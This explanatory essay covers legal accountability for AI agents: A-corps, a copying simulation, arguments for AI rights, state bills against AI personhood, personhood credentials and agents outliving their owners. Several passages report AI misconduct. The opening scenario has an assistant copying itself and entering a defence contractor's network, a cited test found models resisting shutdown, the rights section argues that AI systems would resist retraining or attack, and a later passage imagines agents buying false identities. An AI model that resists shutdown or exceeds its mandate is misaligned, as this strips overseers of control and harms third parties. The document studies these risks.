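Holding principals responsible works only if a court can find the right one. In *How to Count AIs*, the law professors Yonathan Arbel and Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein illustrate the difficulty with a story set in 2030. A man lets his AI assistant improve his slow internet connection. It starts 17 copies of itself, consults another company's model and sends out cheap open-source agents. Three months later the FBI visits him because his home has been using a defence contractor's network. The open-source agents no longer exist, the remaining agents all say they followed instructions, and nobody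 recognises the agent that approved the connection.

Arbel and colleagues separate the problem of "thin" identity, which means tying each action to a human principal, much as banks must know who their customers are, from that of "thick" identity. The latter means sorting agents into units with stable goals, so that a penalty reaches whatever caused the harm. They compare agents to identical twins, whom punishment won't deter if one always takes the blame for the other and the other doesn't care. A court has to penalise both twins if they share everything.

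One argument for penalising agents themselves is that even a careful owner cannot foresee everything her agent does, and she may be abroad, bankrupt or dead when the victim sues. But if the agent has copied itself, it is unclear what to penalise, because the copies may share one goal or each may pursue only its own task. In one set of shutdown tests, models that already resisted being switched off resisted more when the prompt described them as the only copy.

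One proposed solution is the "A-corp", a company that people own and AI agents run. A public register would name the owners. The company's chief agent would hold a digital key and issue limited permissions to other agents, for instance to spend up to $100 or to view network settings without changing them. Each action would carry a signature that outsiders could check, and any signed action would count as the company's. A court would then not need to know how many agents were involved or whether they still existed.

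Damages would come out of money the agents need for computing, so agents that plan ahead would have a reason to avoid harm. This seems optimistic for some existing agents. Anthropic's first AI shopkeeper quoted prices without checking its costs, and an agent like that is unlikely to weigh the risk of a lawsuit. Arbel and colleagues also expect badly run A-corps to go bankrupt, which would remove harmful agents even if none of them planned ahead. In the market Pilgrim and colleagues simulated, fines for wrong answers favoured accurate agents, but the program detected every mistake, while victims and courts will miss some.

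A second weakness is that owners would normally lose only what they had invested. If an A-corp with $5,000 caused $200,000 of damage, the victim might recover a fortieth of the loss. Courts can make owners pay more if the owners gave the company too little capital, mixed its money with their own or committed fraud. Arbel and colleagues think registration and capital costs would discourage owners from spreading agents across thousands of tiny companies. Whether they would depends on how much capital the law requires, because an owner who can copy an agent for almost nothing gains more from splitting agents up this way than an ordinary business does.

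### When a copy counts as a participant

An A-corp is one participant, however many copies it contains. Gurney and Morstatter (2026) simulated three other rules in *Beyond Named Mechanisms* to show that the same act of copying can have different economic meanings. They began with 16 providers of route planning and made one exact copy of each provider's planning skill. Eight customers posted 64 paid tasks, which competed for four slots of computing time.

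| Rule | What copying creates | Who owes the work | Who gets paid | Participants at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New supplier | An independent provider that owns its skill | The provider that takes the task | That provider | 40 |
| Licensed capacity | More capacity for the original owner; a temporary worker program does each task | The temporary program | The owner of the skill | 24 |
| Successor | A new member of the original provider's "lineage" | The whole lineage jointly | The member that does the task | 40 |

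Under the first and third rules, the 16 original providers, 16 copies and 8 customers make 40 participants. Under the second, the copies don't count, which leaves 24. Another 64 temporary programs did the work, one for each task, but none had an account. The tasks, routes and completion times were identical in all three runs.

Copying an agent adds a participant to a market only if the rules count the copy as one. If a trade body gave every participant a vote, the 16 copies would have 40% of the votes under the first and third rules, without doing any more work, and none under the second. Current law is closest to the second rule, because starting another instance doesn't create a new legal person.

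The rules would also affect who is liable when a task fails. In the licensed version, the owner collects the payment while the duty falls on a temporary program that has no money and soon disappears. The customer might have nobody to claim from, whereas today a court would usually hold the business that took the order responsible. In the successor version, the customer would have a claim against the whole lineage. Every task in the simulation succeeded, so these differences did not affect the results. Gurney and Morstatter also did not test which rule is more efficient or how agents would try to exploit the rules.

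### The case for giving agents rights

In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue that future AI systems with human-level abilities should have the right to make contracts, hold property and sue for harm. They base this on human safety and don't assume that such systems would be conscious.

Under current law, AI systems are the property of the companies that make them. A company would want to switch off or retrain a system whose goals differed from its own. A capable system would therefore have a reason to resist, and people would have a reason to strike first. Salib and Goldstein model this as a prisoner's dilemma. Whatever the other side does, each does better by attacking, even though both would be better off at peace.

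A right not to be switched off would not solve the problem, they argue, because people could not credibly promise to respect it as AI became more powerful. Contracts are more likely to work because both sides gain and each deal is small enough for a court to enforce. For example, people might provide computing power in return for a new medicine. Suppose a successful attack would gain an AI system 50 units of benefit once, while trade brings it 10 a year. Trade is worth more if it lasts more than five years, as long as the system cares about the future and expects people to keep their side of the bargain.

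People must also still have something to sell. For this, Salib and Goldstein rely partly on comparative advantage, which may leave people with poorly paid work. If agents had property rights and kept their earnings, their owners would also lose income that might otherwise replace wages. A-corps avoid this problem because people own them.

Salib and Goldstein accept that such rights would not prevent every conflict. Their argument is also much weaker for today's agents, most of which cannot cover their own costs and pose no comparable threat to the companies that run them.

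### Opposition to legal personhood

Pope Leo XIV rejected legal personhood for AI in an October speech to scientists, *Partecipanti all'Incontro promosso dalla Pontificia Accademia per la Vita* (2026). He called machines tools, not persons, and warned that giving them rights or personhood could obscure human responsibility and leave victims to "confront a faceless entity" (English wording from Catholic Culture's *Pope offers scientists 5 considerations in guiding AI’s development*). He also said that decisions about life, freedom and the use of force must remain under effective, informed and responsible human control.

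The A-corp partly answers his worry about victims, since they could look up the company's owner in a register. But if the owner's liability stopped at $5,000, she would not pay for most of the harm. His demand for informed control is also stricter than requiring every agent to have an owner, because an owner who is easy to find may still know nothing about what her agent decided.

American legislators have acted on similar concerns. *Can AI be conscious in Ohio*, a forum post that summarises a longer report, counts twelve states where legislators have introduced bills against AI personhood or consciousness, and four where they have passed one:

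- Idaho's 2022 law denies personhood to AI, and also to animals, objects and parts of the environment. It leaves existing companies' status alone, according to the text in *Idaho Legislation*.
- North Dakota passed a similar law in 2023.
- Utah followed in 2024. An animal rights group, the Nonhuman Rights Project, has challenged the law in court, and the case was still pending in June 2026.
- Tennessee's law took effect on 23 April 2026, according to the law firm Orrick. Its definition of a "person" excludes AI, algorithms, software, hardware and any type of machine, according to the bill tracker FastDemocracy.

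In June, The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) still listed Tennessee's bill as pending, along with bills in Ohio, South Carolina, Washington and Missouri. Oklahoma's House passed its bill by 94 votes to 2 in March, but LegiList's *HB 3546* (2026), last updated on 21 April, records no enactment. In September, a Kentucky legislator proposed a law that would keep AI from being considered a person and stop people from using it to avoid criminal liability, according to James's *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'* (2026).

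The bills' sponsors give different reasons. Oklahoma's sponsor said that AI "should not have any more rights than a hammer would", according to SAN's *States rush to deny AI personhood amid growing fight*. Tennessee's sponsor pointed to AI chief executives and chatbots on ballots in Tennessee House GOP's *Bill Responds to AI Chatbots on ballots, robot CEOs, and tragic deaths* (2026). Besides addressing legal status, Ohio's bill declares that no AI system is conscious, and its sponsor cited the belief that God made humans in his image.

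These laws change little for now, because no state treated AI as a person before. They prevent an agent from claiming rights in its own name, but not an owner from letting an agent run her company. Critics mainly object that the laws are permanent. The Regulatory Review suggests that they should expire after ten years unless legislators renew them, or that a major scientific assessment should trigger a review.

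### Identity checks and proof of personhood

Denying agents legal personhood doesn't help a website tell them from people. Ordinary identity checks can help, but they reveal who the person is. Proof of personhood is meant to show only that a real person is present and has not registered before.

Steven Adler, Zoë Hitzig and colleagues describe one version in *Personhood credentials* (2024). A government or another trusted body checks once, perhaps face to face, that someone is a real person and puts a digital credential on her phone. When she joins a website, the phone proves that she holds a valid credential and produces a code that is always the same for that site. The site can block a second account without learning her name, and two sites cannot link her accounts by comparing codes. A city could use these codes to limit each resident to one comment.

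The credential doesn't prove that its holder wrote the comment, and the holder could sell or rent it. If people charged $20 to lend theirs, 50,000 fake comments would cost an operator $1 million. That would stop most campaigns, though perhaps not an industry with billions at stake. Hu and Fangting point out that the more a credential lets its holder do, the more a false one is worth. They imagine agents hiring people to pass face or iris scans for them.

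Privacy depends on who runs the system. A badly designed system could let the issuer record every site a person visits, and a government that can cancel credentials could shut critics out of public debate. Some systems also collect sensitive data, such as the iris scans that the company now called World uses to issue its credential. In March 2024, Spain's data protection authority ordered the company to stop scanning.

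Strict checks also exclude people who are entitled to take part. Roughly 800 million people worldwide have no official proof of identity. Karthik Muralidharan, Paul Niehaus and Sandip Sukhtankar ran a randomised study (2020) of the fingerprint checks that the Indian state of Jharkhand required for subsidised food. They found that the checks did not reduce theft and that people who had not previously registered an ID received 10% less food aid. A city that required a credential for every comment could likewise prevent some residents from commenting while keeping agents out. It could reduce this harm by letting people register at a library or speak at a meeting instead.

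### When the principal dies

If a person starts an AI agent with a valid credential, the credential may still work after she dies. A human agent's authority to act for someone generally ends when that person dies or, in many US states, when the agent learns of the death. An AI agent is part of the dead person's property, so it passes to her estate along with her accounts, and the executor can switch it off.

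When the owner of an AI agent dies, her executor has to know that the agent exists. If a grocery's owner dies on Friday, her agent may still order milk on Monday, and whether her estate owes the money could depend on the state and on what the dairy knew. This usually doesn't last long, because the bank freezes her accounts when it learns of the death and the agent's payments fail. If the agent pays for its computing in cryptocurrency, there is no bank to stop those payments.

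Hu and Fangting explore a remedy through a fictional technical standard dated 2035. The standard requires every agent on a blockchain to have a human owner and a named heir. When a registry confirms the owner's death, the heir can claim the agent. If nobody does, registered humans vote on who should take it, and if too few vote, it becomes common property.

They then look for ways to defeat their own rules. Thieves could bribe officials to declare a living owner dead, or someone could kill her to inherit a profitable agent. An agent could also buy a false human identity and name it as the heir, so the register would show a human owner who did not exist. Stronger checks would make each trick harder, but they would further reduce privacy and exclude more people.

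A simpler precaution would be to let an agent's authority expire unless its owner renews it, say every month. A-corps could do this for subordinate agents, because their permissions can have time limits. The grocery owner's agent would then stop within weeks of her death even if nobody knew about it. But it would also stop if she forgot to renew, and her shop might run out of milk.
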